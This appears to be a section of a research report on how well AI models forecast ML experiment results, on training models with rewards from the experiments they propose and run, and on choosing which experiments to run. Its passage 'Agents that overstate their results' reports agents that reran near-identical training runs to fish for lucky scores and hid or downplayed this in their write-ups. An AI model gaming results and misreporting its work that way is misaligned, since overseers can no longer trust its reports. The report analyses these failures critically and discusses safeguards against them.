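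### What a score below chance means

Before training, Qwen3 scored 20.1% on Mule and colleagues' test, and 2.7% when they tried it on Wen and colleagues' pairs. These low scores probably result from the scoring rule mentioned earlier rather than from consistently backwards judgment. Both groups give a model credit only if it picks the winner whichever idea is listed first, so a model that always picks the first idea scores zero.

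Let s be this strict score and c the share of pairs on which the model picks the same idea both times. If the model changes its answer, it is right exactly once, so its ordinary accuracy over the two orders is

> s + (1 − c)/2

Independent random guesses give c = 0.5 and s = 0.25, with an ordinary accuracy of 50%. If the untrained Qwen3 was guessing on Wen and colleagues' pairs, its strict score of 2.7% means that it gave the same answer both times on about 5% of them.

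Training therefore partly taught these models to ignore the order. Mule and colleagues report that their trained models were consistent on more than 85% of pairs, so the best one's ordinary accuracy was between 77% and 85%. That is a real improvement on guessing, but a smaller one than the rise from 20% suggests. GPT-5's strict score also understates its judgment. If it was consistent on 80% of pairs, its ordinary accuracy was 71%, and the trained model's lead was 6 to 14 points instead of 16.

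The same correction applies to Wen and colleagues' conclusion that models without special training, including OpenAI's o3, do no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1's 51.9% is chance-level only if it never changed its answer when the order of a pair was swapped. If it answered 80% of pairs consistently, its ordinary accuracy would be about 62%. The human experts saw each pair in only one order, so 50% is the right standard for them, and the strict rule put the trained system at a disadvantage against them.

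### What the labels teach

Both datasets contain only published results. A paper usually introduces a method that beats its baselines, and its authors may have tuned the new method more carefully, so a judge could score well just by recognizing which idea is new. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions didn't mislead it much either.

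They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. So the system may use such features, but it doesn't depend on any one of them.

Leaderboard labels also reflect differences between papers, which are often written years apart. An idea may win because a later team had a larger model to build on. On the pairs with the widest gaps, nearly all of Mule and colleagues' trained models were much more accurate when the newer idea won. The researchers argue that newer ideas are often stronger. That is true of a leaderboard's history, but it doesn't help a team choose between two ideas it came up with at the same time.

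Their training and test ideas also come from the same years and often the same leaderboards, so the model could learn what worked on a benchmark at the time. Wen and colleagues' pairs test forecasting better because they include later ideas. On 1,750 of those pairs, the model that had scored 77.1% scored 63.4%, and the best of the versions that explain their choices scored 67.5%. This shows that a good part of the skill carried over. However, Qwen3 came out in 2025, and its training data may include some of the papers.

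Run-to-run noise also makes some labels wrong, but a judge's score puts an upper bound on how many. If labels are flipped at random with probability f, even a perfect judge scores only 1 − f, so a score of 77% means that f can't be much above 23%. This bound doesn't hold if the errors are predictable. For example, a judge that has learned to expect careful tuning of new methods would get credit for predicting the wrong winner.

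### Predicting the size of a gain

To judge whether an idea is worth its cost, a team needs to know the size of the gain, not just which idea wins. Bansal and colleagues asked for predictions of the exact scores of 269 ideas. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had the R² of 0.49 mentioned earlier and got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. Its R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying offensive comments to 0.39 on recognizing dog breeds.

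Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models they tested underestimate large changes. When they fitted a line to the predictions as a function of the actual changes, the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61. But any imperfect forecaster should have a slope below 1, because the largest results are partly surprises. A team has the prediction and wants to know the result, so it needs the line fitted the other way. R² is the product of the two slopes, so that line has a slope of

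> 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

The actual gain therefore averages about 8 when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 10. Its forecasts are slightly too large for this purpose, and the team should shrink them by a fifth. The same calculation gives slopes of 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models.

Past results improved such forecasts more than a better model or longer reasoning did. Wang and colleagues had 13 language models predict the gains from changes to a small pretraining recipe, with and without 320 records of earlier experiments. The weakest model with the records had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the measured gains, versus 0.62 for the strongest model without them. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. The nearest-neighbours method alone reached 0.78, so some of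 the records may describe close variants of the tested changes.

Better forecasts also led to better choices. Claude Opus 5 selected 3 of 16 candidates in each of five pretraining setups. Its selections fell short of the best gain by an average of 0.0025 bits per byte without past results and 0.0012 with records from the other four setups, compared with 0.0111 for random selection. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from what the model already knew, and the records roughly halved the remaining shortfall.

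Foster and colleagues found language models unreliable at predicting exact scores, so they asked a model to compare candidates instead. Their research agent proposed 15 programs at a time, and the model chose one to run. In 24 hours, this raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. An agent that could see every candidate's validation score before choosing would have reached 0.748. Prediction alone therefore achieved 42% of the available improvement, and adding pilots increased this to 70%.

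### Experts and models with the same budget

Researchers usually run a series of experiments, using each result to choose the next. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to test this whole process on eight new tasks, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. A person or model in the role of Researcher describes each experiment in words. The same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description.

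Each Researcher gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU and sees only validation scores. The final result comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure compares two Researchers at the final score of the weaker one:

> compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach that score / GPU-hours the model needs

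If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert ends with after 40, the multiplier is 2. The table also gives the final score, on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
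| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours to do what took the best expert 40. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six attempts per task against the best of about three experts. The interval is wide mainly because results vary so much between the eight tasks. Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Its advantage in the final score was much smaller, at 14%.

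The experts handled noise better. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure the run-to-run spread, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

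This weakness may not have hurt the models much, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scoring that usually takes under ten minutes. In a noisier setting, a Researcher that doesn't repeat runs would often build on lucky results. The tasks need only one GPU, so they don't test whether a Researcher can tell which ideas will work at a larger scale. They also don't test how well it chooses problems.

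Four of the tasks had a second version that hid the scoring method, so the Researcher had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions, which the experts did not attempt. The drop is not statistically significant with only four tasks, but it suggests that some of the models' success depends on having a clear score to improve.

### Forecasts measured against the noise

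Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. A model read the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same attempt, then predicted the new validation score. For each prediction, they calculated

> scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores

If scores typically changed by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that missed by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5. They capped the error at 2 so that a few failed experiments would not dominate the average.

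Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. The smallest error any forecaster could achieve is an estimated 0.211, based on the nine re-runs of 24 experiments mentioned earlier. Even someone who knew every experiment's true average would have this error, because each recorded score comes from a single noisy run.

The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. It would be wrong to subtract 0.211 and conclude that their own error is only 0.20. Independent errors add as squares, so if the errors are roughly normal, the models' own error is

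> √(0.41² − 0.211²) ≈ 0.35

Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the forecasts rather than from noise in training or scoring. The true noise floor is somewhat higher, because the re-runs left out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description. Bansal and colleagues found that this variation was small in their tasks. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 of the 66 pairs of results differed by at most a quarter of the typical spread between ideas.

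No experts made predictions in this part of TasteVal, so it can't show whether the models forecast better than people. But its noise floor makes the models' errors much easier to interpret. Wen et al., Mule et al., and Bansal et al. have no repeated runs for their test ideas, so it isn't clear how much higher than 77%, or an R² of 0.49, a perfect forecaster would score.

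## Training models on experiments they propose and run

The forecasting tests used experiments that other people had chosen. A model can also learn from the results of experiments it proposes, which gives it evidence about the kinds of ideas it tends to have. But the results then depend on what it proposes, so training can reward ideas for being easy to code or quick to run.

### Turning ideas into rewards

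In January 2026 Si and colleagues tested this approach on two tasks. The first was the 25-minute pretraining recipe described earlier. The second was to improve GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems within a fixed time. The score on the second task was the highest validation accuracy at any point in the run, and the original code scored 48.0%.

In Si and colleagues' automated executor, a language model reads an idea and the existing code, then writes ten candidate edits in parallel. If an edit doesn't apply cleanly to the code, the model can revise it up to twice. The system takes the first edit that applies cleanly, finds free GPUs and runs the experiment. That edit can still contain a bug, and the system doesn't retry if the program crashes while running. Si and colleagues also locked the scoring code, because several early proposals had let the model in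 the experiment see the text it was supposed to predict.

The reward was accuracy in one task and one divided by the loss in the other, and ideas whose code failed earned zero. Whether an idea earned anything depended heavily on which model coded it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% of them ran. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, 42% ran, so at least half of the ideas that ran with Claude would have earned zero with GPT-5.

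Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, to propose better ideas.

| | Mathematics task | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per update | 256 | 128 |
| Updates | 40 | 68 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Best reward in each group | No clear trend | No clear trend |

Training took about 10,000 experiments on the first task and 8,700 on the second. Average reward rose on both, but the best ideas did not improve. On the pretraining task, the model converged on two simple proposals, replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm and averaging the weights. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

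### Why the best ideas did not improve

Failed code is penalized, so fewer failures could explain most or all of the increase in average reward. The original pretraining recipe ends at a loss of 3.255, which would earn a reward of 0.307. If every working idea had matched it, the rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. Similarly, if working ideas on the mathematics task had an average accuracy of 45%, the rise from 0.253 to 0.343 would mean that the share that ran rose from 56% to 76%.

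Si and colleagues also describe the pretraining result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Each figure is the reciprocal of an average reward that counts failed code as zero, so the fall doesn't show that the working ideas got better.

The reward gave good ideas only slightly larger GRPO advantages than harmless ones. The table shows these advantages for a hypothetical group in which 63% of ideas match the old recipe and the rest fail.

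| Result | Loss | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed code | – | 0 | −1.31 |
| No change from the old recipe | 3.255 | 0.307 | +0.76 |
| Best recipe found by the separate search | 3.141 | 0.318 | +0.84 |

The best recipe gets only about 10% more credit than a change that does nothing. An idea that good would need a 96.5% chance of running to have a higher expected reward than a harmless change that always runs. The training record fits this explanation. During the first 20 updates, ideas that followed the longest reasoning failed more often than those that followed the shortest, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training.

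A lack of exploration probably contributed too. GRPO gave no reward for trying something new, and every update used the same prompt. By the end, only 9 of the 128 ideas in a group differed from the two common proposals, compared with 77 at the start. If the quality of these other ideas followed a normal distribution, the best of 77 would be 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 9 only 1.5. The best result could therefore stagnate even if the average quality of these ideas improved.

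Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas. None of the three remedies gave clear gains in the first few updates, so the researchers stopped those runs early. This is weak evidence against the exploration explanation, since the remedies had little time to work and left the penalty for failure in place.

Run-to-run noise is a less likely cause on the pretraining task. The 0.008 noise in the loss from the earlier examples changes the reward by less than 0.001, or about 1/200 of the spread in the group above. Most of that spread came from failures. If the executor never failed and the ideas were nearly equal, GRPO would amplify the noise by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

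A direct test would be to give failed code the same reward as the old recipe. That reward would better reflect the consequences of failure, because a team whose experiment fails can keep its current recipe and loses only what it spent on the run. If the model still converged on two ideas, the failure penalty could not be the main cause.

### Search with the same executor

Si and colleagues' evolutionary search did find better recipes, with far fewer experiments. Three stronger models proposed the ideas, and the search tested 500 per model on the mathematics task and 800 on the pretraining task. By the second round of revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recipe for the mathematics task reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The model had found that a simpler training objective worked better in this setup, and then tuned the settings.

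On pretraining, the search's best recipe needed 19.7 minutes to reach the target loss, while the best human recipe takes under 2.1 minutes. Learning from earlier results helped, because GPT-5 did better with the search than when it proposed the same number of ideas, up to 240, without seeing results. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search continued, while the other two models stopped improving early.

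In GRPO, an ambitious proposal that crashes can get a negative advantage, which makes the next ambitious proposal less likely. The search doesn't have this effect because it only builds new variants from ideas that beat the old recipe. This may be why it found better recipes, but it also used stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how it treats failures.

The 69.4% is the highest validation score among hundreds of ideas, so the winner's curse probably inflates it somewhat, though hardly by the full 21 points. Si and colleagues did not test their best recipes on larger models or other datasets, so neither the search nor the training shows that a model can learn from small experiments which ideas will work at a larger target scale.

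### Learning from cheap experiments and testing on expensive ones

Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, tested transfer to larger experiments directly. Their agent chooses settings for four kinds of experiment: model architecture, pretraining, reinforcement learning and the mixture of training data. It gets between one and five trials and sees the result of each before choosing the next. The smaller experiments use models with up to 3 billion weights and 10 billion training tokens, and the larger ones use up to 7 billion weights and 20 billion tokens. At these upper limits, the larger experiments take about five times as much compute.

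During training, the researchers looked up each experiment's result in a table that had taken over a million GPU-hours to produce, instead of running the experiment. The agent saw the best settings from the smallest experiments and had to choose settings for medium-sized ones. In the test, it saw results from the medium-sized experiments and had to choose settings for the large ones. This teaches it how good settings change with scale, rather than which settings work best at one scale.

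Its reward for T trials with results y₁ to y_T was

> reward = −(T × best − sum of results) / (T × best − T × worst)

where "best" and "worst" are the best and worst results for the task. If the worst setting scores 0, the best scores 10 and the agent's three trials score 8, 9 and 10, the shortfall is 3 out of a possible 30 and the reward is −0.1. Repeating a setting or proposing an invalid one gives −1.

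The test measured regret, which is the gap between the agent's best trial and the best known result, as a share of the gap between the best and worst results. The table shows average regret for an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

| Training | Average regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.247 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 |
| Imitating successful attempts only | 0.144 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 |

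This is good evidence that lessons from smaller experiments can carry over to moderately larger ones. In one example, the untrained agent chose the highest available learning rate, 0.0055, for a model with 536 million weights. The trained agent had learned that larger models tend to need lower rates and chose 0.00195, which improved the result by 0.67%.

The agent chose among settings the researchers had already listed, which is much easier than judging a new idea. Imitation also relied on known answers, because when every attempt at a training task failed, the researchers told the model the best setting and had it write out a path there. A team working on an unsolved problem doesn't have those answers. A lookup table also returns the same result every time, so a setting that scored well by luck keeps earning an inflated reward.

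Guo and colleagues also ran into the failure problem, with about 32% of attempts receiving the minimum reward because of formatting errors, such as a missing number in a list. They replaced each invalid proposal with the most similar valid one, which let most of these attempts earn a meaningful reward.

### Experiments that take different amounts of time

Si and colleagues gave every run a fixed time limit, so their model could not gain by proposing quicker experiments. Without such a limit, a training system may receive results from short experiments first and update the model before the long ones finish. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) studied this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for 12 Kaggle contests, with a separate training run for each contest.

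They estimate the number of results from each kind of program as

> results ≈ probability of proposing it × total training time / time per run

If the model is equally likely to propose a 1-second program and a 100-second one, the formula gives the short program 100 times as many updates. Multiplying each update by the program's run time cancels the difference.

The formula probably overstates the bias in a long training run. If each machine proposes a new program whenever it finishes the last, it will eventually complete as many slow programs as fast ones, since it proposes both equally often. The slow results still arrive later, and a time limit may stop some slow programs before they finish, so fast programs can influence the model before slow ones do.

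In the experiments, the model did come to favor fast programs. On one text-classification task, it settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. In a test of the correction for run time, the corrected version found a slower method that scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the uncorrected version. Across all tasks, the correction improved the best scores by an average of 3.85%. Run times still fell during training, which the researchers attribute to good programs often being fast.

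Giving partial credit to failed programs helped much more, improving the best scores by 22%. A separate copy of the original model inserted messages into each program to show which steps it completed, such as loading the data, and the program earned 0.1 for each one. The improvement suggests that learning from failures was the harder problem in these tasks. However, the reward came from the same grader that produced the final scores, and Yang and colleagues reported the best of 128 programs, so some of the improvement may come from fitting to the test.

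### Accepting only gains larger than the noise

Search loops that keep any edit that improves the score, often called autoresearch loops, need a way to distinguish real improvements from seed noise. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) ran the starting configuration with ten seeds to measure its average score and standard deviation, σ. After the search, they re-ran the leading configurations with new seeds and accepted one only if its average beat the starting average by at least 2σ.

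They tested the rule on two problems in which a neural network learns to steer a spacecraft. In the first, the average final distance from the target fell from 4.04 to 0.10 meters, a gain of 15σ. In the second, the gain was 5.2σ. Both gains easily passed, so the results don't show how well the rule works on the small gains that are common in machine learning.

Re-running the candidates changed the researchers' final choice in the first and second problems. In the second, where lower scores are better, the configuration with the best single run scored 0.33 on that run but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. The researchers chose another configuration because it averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

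A threshold of 2σ is strict when each average comes from ten runs. If both configurations are equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is only 0.45σ, so the rule requires a gain of about 4.5 standard errors and would usually reject a real gain of 1σ. The noise can also change as the model improves. In the first problem, it fell from 0.26 meters for the starting configuration to 0.007 meters for the final one. A loop that kept using the original figure would reject every later improvement, because the whole remaining error was smaller than the threshold.

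### Predicting which edit to run

A loop can also save experiments by comparing several edits before running one. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) first tested such comparisons on records from earlier loops. Language models compared two proposed edits in both orders and gave a verdict only if they picked the same edit each time. The verdicts were right 82.8% of the time near the start of a loop, but only 56.9% of the time once the loop had accepted at least three changes. Showing the models a few similar past edits, and whether each had worked, raised the latter figure to 83.5%.

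The labels count any improvement as a success, however small. Some of the successes late in a loop may be luck, because the average gain in these records had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3% by then. But noise can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. On the later pairs for which the models gave a verdict both with and without past results, accuracy was 63.4% without them and 82.5% with them. Past results could not have helped that much if the labels had been mostly random.

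Ji and Ding then ran live loops of 100 experiments each, starting from a small pretraining script, with five seeds per method.

| Method | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Propose one edit and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run the predicted best | 8.4% |
| The same, with similar past results | 10.7% |

Proposing more ideas didn't help until the loop also chose among them. The version that used past results also beat the simplest loop on image classification and time-series forecasting. These loops kept any edit that scored better, so the winner's curse may inflate all the final scores, but every method ran the same number of experiments.

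### Improving the proxy during the search

Sometimes a team can measure the score it cares about only a few times. In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, teams predict how human cells respond when researchers switch off particular genes, and can submit only two entries a day for official scoring. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-day attempt in which AI agents ran 4,550 experiments but received only 47 official scores. For the rest, the agents relied on a local substitute for the official test.

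Scores on the first version of the local test had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official scores. Early on, one entry gained six times as much on the local test as it did officially. Part of the problem was that one official measure is zero for any error above a threshold. Every entry had scored zero on it, so the agents couldn't tell whether a change had reduced the error. After a researcher noticed this, the system began tracking the error itself. The next improvement raised the best official score from 0.134 to 0.179, the largest gain of the campaign.

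The agents revised the local test whenever it disagreed with the official results, and later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88. Some of this rise may come from fitting the test to the official scores they already had. Even so, the final entry scored 0.220 on new cell lines, close to its 0.234 on the lines used during the campaign, so the improvement was mostly real. A few results that are hard to obtain can thus make thousands of easily obtained ones more useful, provided the team uses them to correct the easier test as well as to choose a winner.

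### Agents that overstate their results

A training system also needs an accurate record of what an agent tried. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of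 its write-up entirely.

Training on such write-ups would reward repeating runs until one scores well by chance. Newer models' work still needs checking. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than either agent, probably because it had memorized the published method, but its write-up didn't mention that method.

The executor can keep the full list of runs and calculate the reward itself, so the agent's account of the runs doesn't affect the reward. Jain and Linares's loop rejects any configuration it has already tried, but an agent could get around that rule by changing a setting slightly. Scoring the final method on new seeds that the agent can't choose is a better safeguard.

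## What a result costs and which experiments to run

Testing a method again on new seeds, writing a second implementation or running a larger check makes its result more trustworthy, but the same resources could have tested other ideas. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a run costs and what else the money could buy. Calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

### The price of a result

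Si and colleagues ran each pretraining idea on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, or 3.3 GPU-hours. A group of 128 ideas took at most 427 GPU-hours, and 68 updates took at most about 29,000, because failed runs stopped early. Jaffe and Sherburn price an H100 GPU at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, each idea cost about $8 to run and all 68 updates cost at most about $73,000, excluding the language model that wrote the code. The 45-hour runs that Lin and colleagues priced would cost over $600 each.

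Salaries can cost more than GPUs. The full budget of 40 GPU-hours for a TasteVal attempt costs $100, which is about 1% of the $9,123 total when an expert runs it and about a third of the $282 total when Claude Opus 5.5 does. Repeating an experiment therefore adds little to an expert's costs beyond the time spent waiting, while a team with AI researchers has more reason to limit its runs.

A model can also save runs by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), but its total cost rose by 53%, because the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved only about $28 of GPU time. If the estimate is right, the thinking would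 pay for itself once the GPU time cost about five times as much.

According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to the final training of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the cost of experiments alone isn't known.

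The budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development computing at a projected $9 billion for 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers.

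Such companies can easily afford small experiments but can still run only a few large ones. A million dollars would buy about 120,000 of the 25-minute runs, or one test at a hundredth the scale of a $100 million training run.

### When a result is worth paying for

A result has practical value only if it could change what the team does. In 1966 Ronald Howard turned this into a formula:

> value of information = expected payoff when the team decides after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best decision it can make now

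Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of lowering the loss by 10 thousandths and a 70% chance of raising it by 5 thousandths. Adopting it untested has an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5 thousandths, so without a test the team would keep the old recipe and gain nothing. Now suppose a small experiment is right 80% of the time, and the team adopts the idea only after a good result. It then adopts a good idea with probability 0.24 and a bad one with probability 0.14. The expected gain is 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5, or 1.7 thousandths, and the team should spend no more on the experiment than that gain is worth. If the experiment were right only 52% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the team would keep the old recipe even after a good result.

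Expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, measures learning instead of payoff:

> expected information gain = entropy before the experiment − average entropy after it

Entropy measures uncertainty. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is −Σp log₂ p, in bits. In the example, entropy falls from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.645, an information gain of 0.236 bits. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes information gain as a special case of the value of information. Information gain is a suitable measure when the goal is knowledge itself.

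An experiment can yield information and still have no value for the decision. If the idea might lower the loss by 100 thousandths instead of 10, the team should adopt it even after a bad result, since the remaining 10% chance of success is worth the risk. The experiment still yields 0.236 bits, but its value for this decision is zero because the team would adopt the idea whatever the result.

### Choosing the next run

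A team with several candidates can apply the same reasoning to each possible run. The knowledge gradient is the amount by which one more run of idea i would raise the team's best estimate, on average:

> KG(i) = expected highest estimate after the run − highest estimate now

If beliefs about the ideas are normal and independent, let t be the standard deviation of the belief about idea i, σ the noise in one run, and d the distance between its estimate and the best of the others. The run will move the estimate by an amount with standard deviation u = t² / √(t² + σ²), and

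> KG(i) = u × [φ(d/u) − (d/u) × Φ(−d/u)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The table uses thousandths of a unit of loss and a noise of 8.

| Idea | Estimated gain | Uncertainty (t) | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0.00 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |

Testing C, the idea with the lowest estimate, is most useful. Another test of A, the current favorite, would almost never change the team's choice because they already know A so well.

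The knowledge gradient measures the value of only the next run, so it can stop too soon. The expert in the earlier example expected one idea to win by 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.002. One pair of runs has practically no chance of reversing that choice, but a hundred pairs would add about 0.0001 to the expected gain. That increase may not be worth 200 runs, but a rule based only on the next run can't make that comparison.

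### More ideas or more repeats

Suppose a team has 64 runs and no opinion about its ideas, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1. It tests K ideas n times each and picks the best average. By the formula for the winner's curse, the expected true gain over an average idea is

> κ / √(1 + σ²/n)

where κ is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Testing more ideas raises κ, and repeating each one reduces the noise. The last column adds an error from the proxy's scale, with a standard deviation of 1, that stays the same in every repeat.

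| Ideas | Runs of each | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Noise 1, scale error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

When the noise is as large as the variation in the ideas' true effects, running 32 ideas twice each is about best, though testing 64 once each is almost as good. When the noise is three times that variation, the team should test between 8 ideas, run eight times each, and 16 ideas, run four times each. Testing 64 ideas once each would then lose about a quarter of the possible gain. If the noise in the loss is 0.008, the first case applies when the ideas' true effects vary by 0.008, and the second when they vary by about 0.0027.

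Scale error shifts the balance back toward testing more ideas, because repeats can't remove it. Having to write code for each idea shifts it toward fewer ideas with more repeats. If implementing an idea uses as much of the budget as three runs, the budget covers ten ideas run three times or twelve run twice, and with a noise of 1 the expected gain falls to about 1.33 either way.

Good research judgment also makes repeats more useful. When a judge rejects the weak proposals, the remaining ideas are closer in quality, so the same run-to-run noise is larger relative to their differences. The team can run every idea once and then repeat only the leaders, much as Hyperband gives longer runs to the candidates that start well.

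### Small runs or large ones

With a smaller model, the team can test more ideas but measures each one less accurately. If small-run results correlate at ρ with true effects at the target scale, the idea with the best small run has an expected gain of ρκ. Suppose the budget covers eight full runs and full runs are perfectly accurate. Testing eight ideas with full runs gives an expected gain of 1.42. Runs at an eighth of the cost would cover 64 ideas and give 1.88 if ρ is 0.8, but only 1.41 if ρ is 0.6. Runs at a hundredth of the cost would cover 800 ideas but give only 1.27 if ρ is 0.4.

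When runs need different amounts of compute, a simple rule is to choose the one with the most value per GPU-hour. In the knowledge-gradient example, if testing C took a run four times as long, its value per unit of compute would fall to 0.25, and B, at 0.32, would be the better choice. The rule can still go wrong by favoring a long series of tiny experiments, none of which could settle the question.

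It also requires an estimate of how far the cheap runs can be trusted, which is hard to get from a few expensive ones. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, explain the difficulty with the standard model

> expensive result = ρ × cheap result + δ

where ρ is now a scaling factor and δ is an error that varies from design to design. A few expensive results can't separate ρ from δ, or show how δ behaves where there are no measurements.

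Their solution is to ask an expert what the cheap simulation leaves out. A language model reads the answer and judges, for pairs of designs, whose simulated result needs the larger correction. The expensive results then determine how much weight these judgments get and can reverse their direction. On a battery-design problem, this reduced the accumulated shortfall from the best design by 61%. In a test of four levels of expert knowledge with four language models, the level of knowledge accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance and the choice of model for about 2%.

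Machine-learning researchers have similar knowledge. For example, they know that repeating data harms small models less than large ones. An expert may know which small experiments to distrust even if they can't predict which idea will work best.

### Experiments that teach the most

The aim changes when the results will become training data. A team looking for a better recipe wants to find a winner, but a judge learns little from an experiment whose result it could already predict. Another way of writing expected information gain makes this clear:

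> expected information gain = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result if the truth were known

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) explain that a good experiment has a result that is uncertain overall but clear under each hypothesis. A pair of ideas is therefore a good one to test when the judge is unsure which idea is better and the flip rate is low.

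| Idea pair | Judge's confidence in the favorite | Flip rate | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious winner | 95% | 5% | 0.17 bits |
| Nearly equal ideas | 50% | 43% | 0.01 bits |
| Clear difference, unknown direction | 50% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

The judge's uncertainty is the same for the last two pairs, but running each idea in a pair once gives about fifty times as much information for the last pair as for the one before it. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone would waste many runs on near ties.

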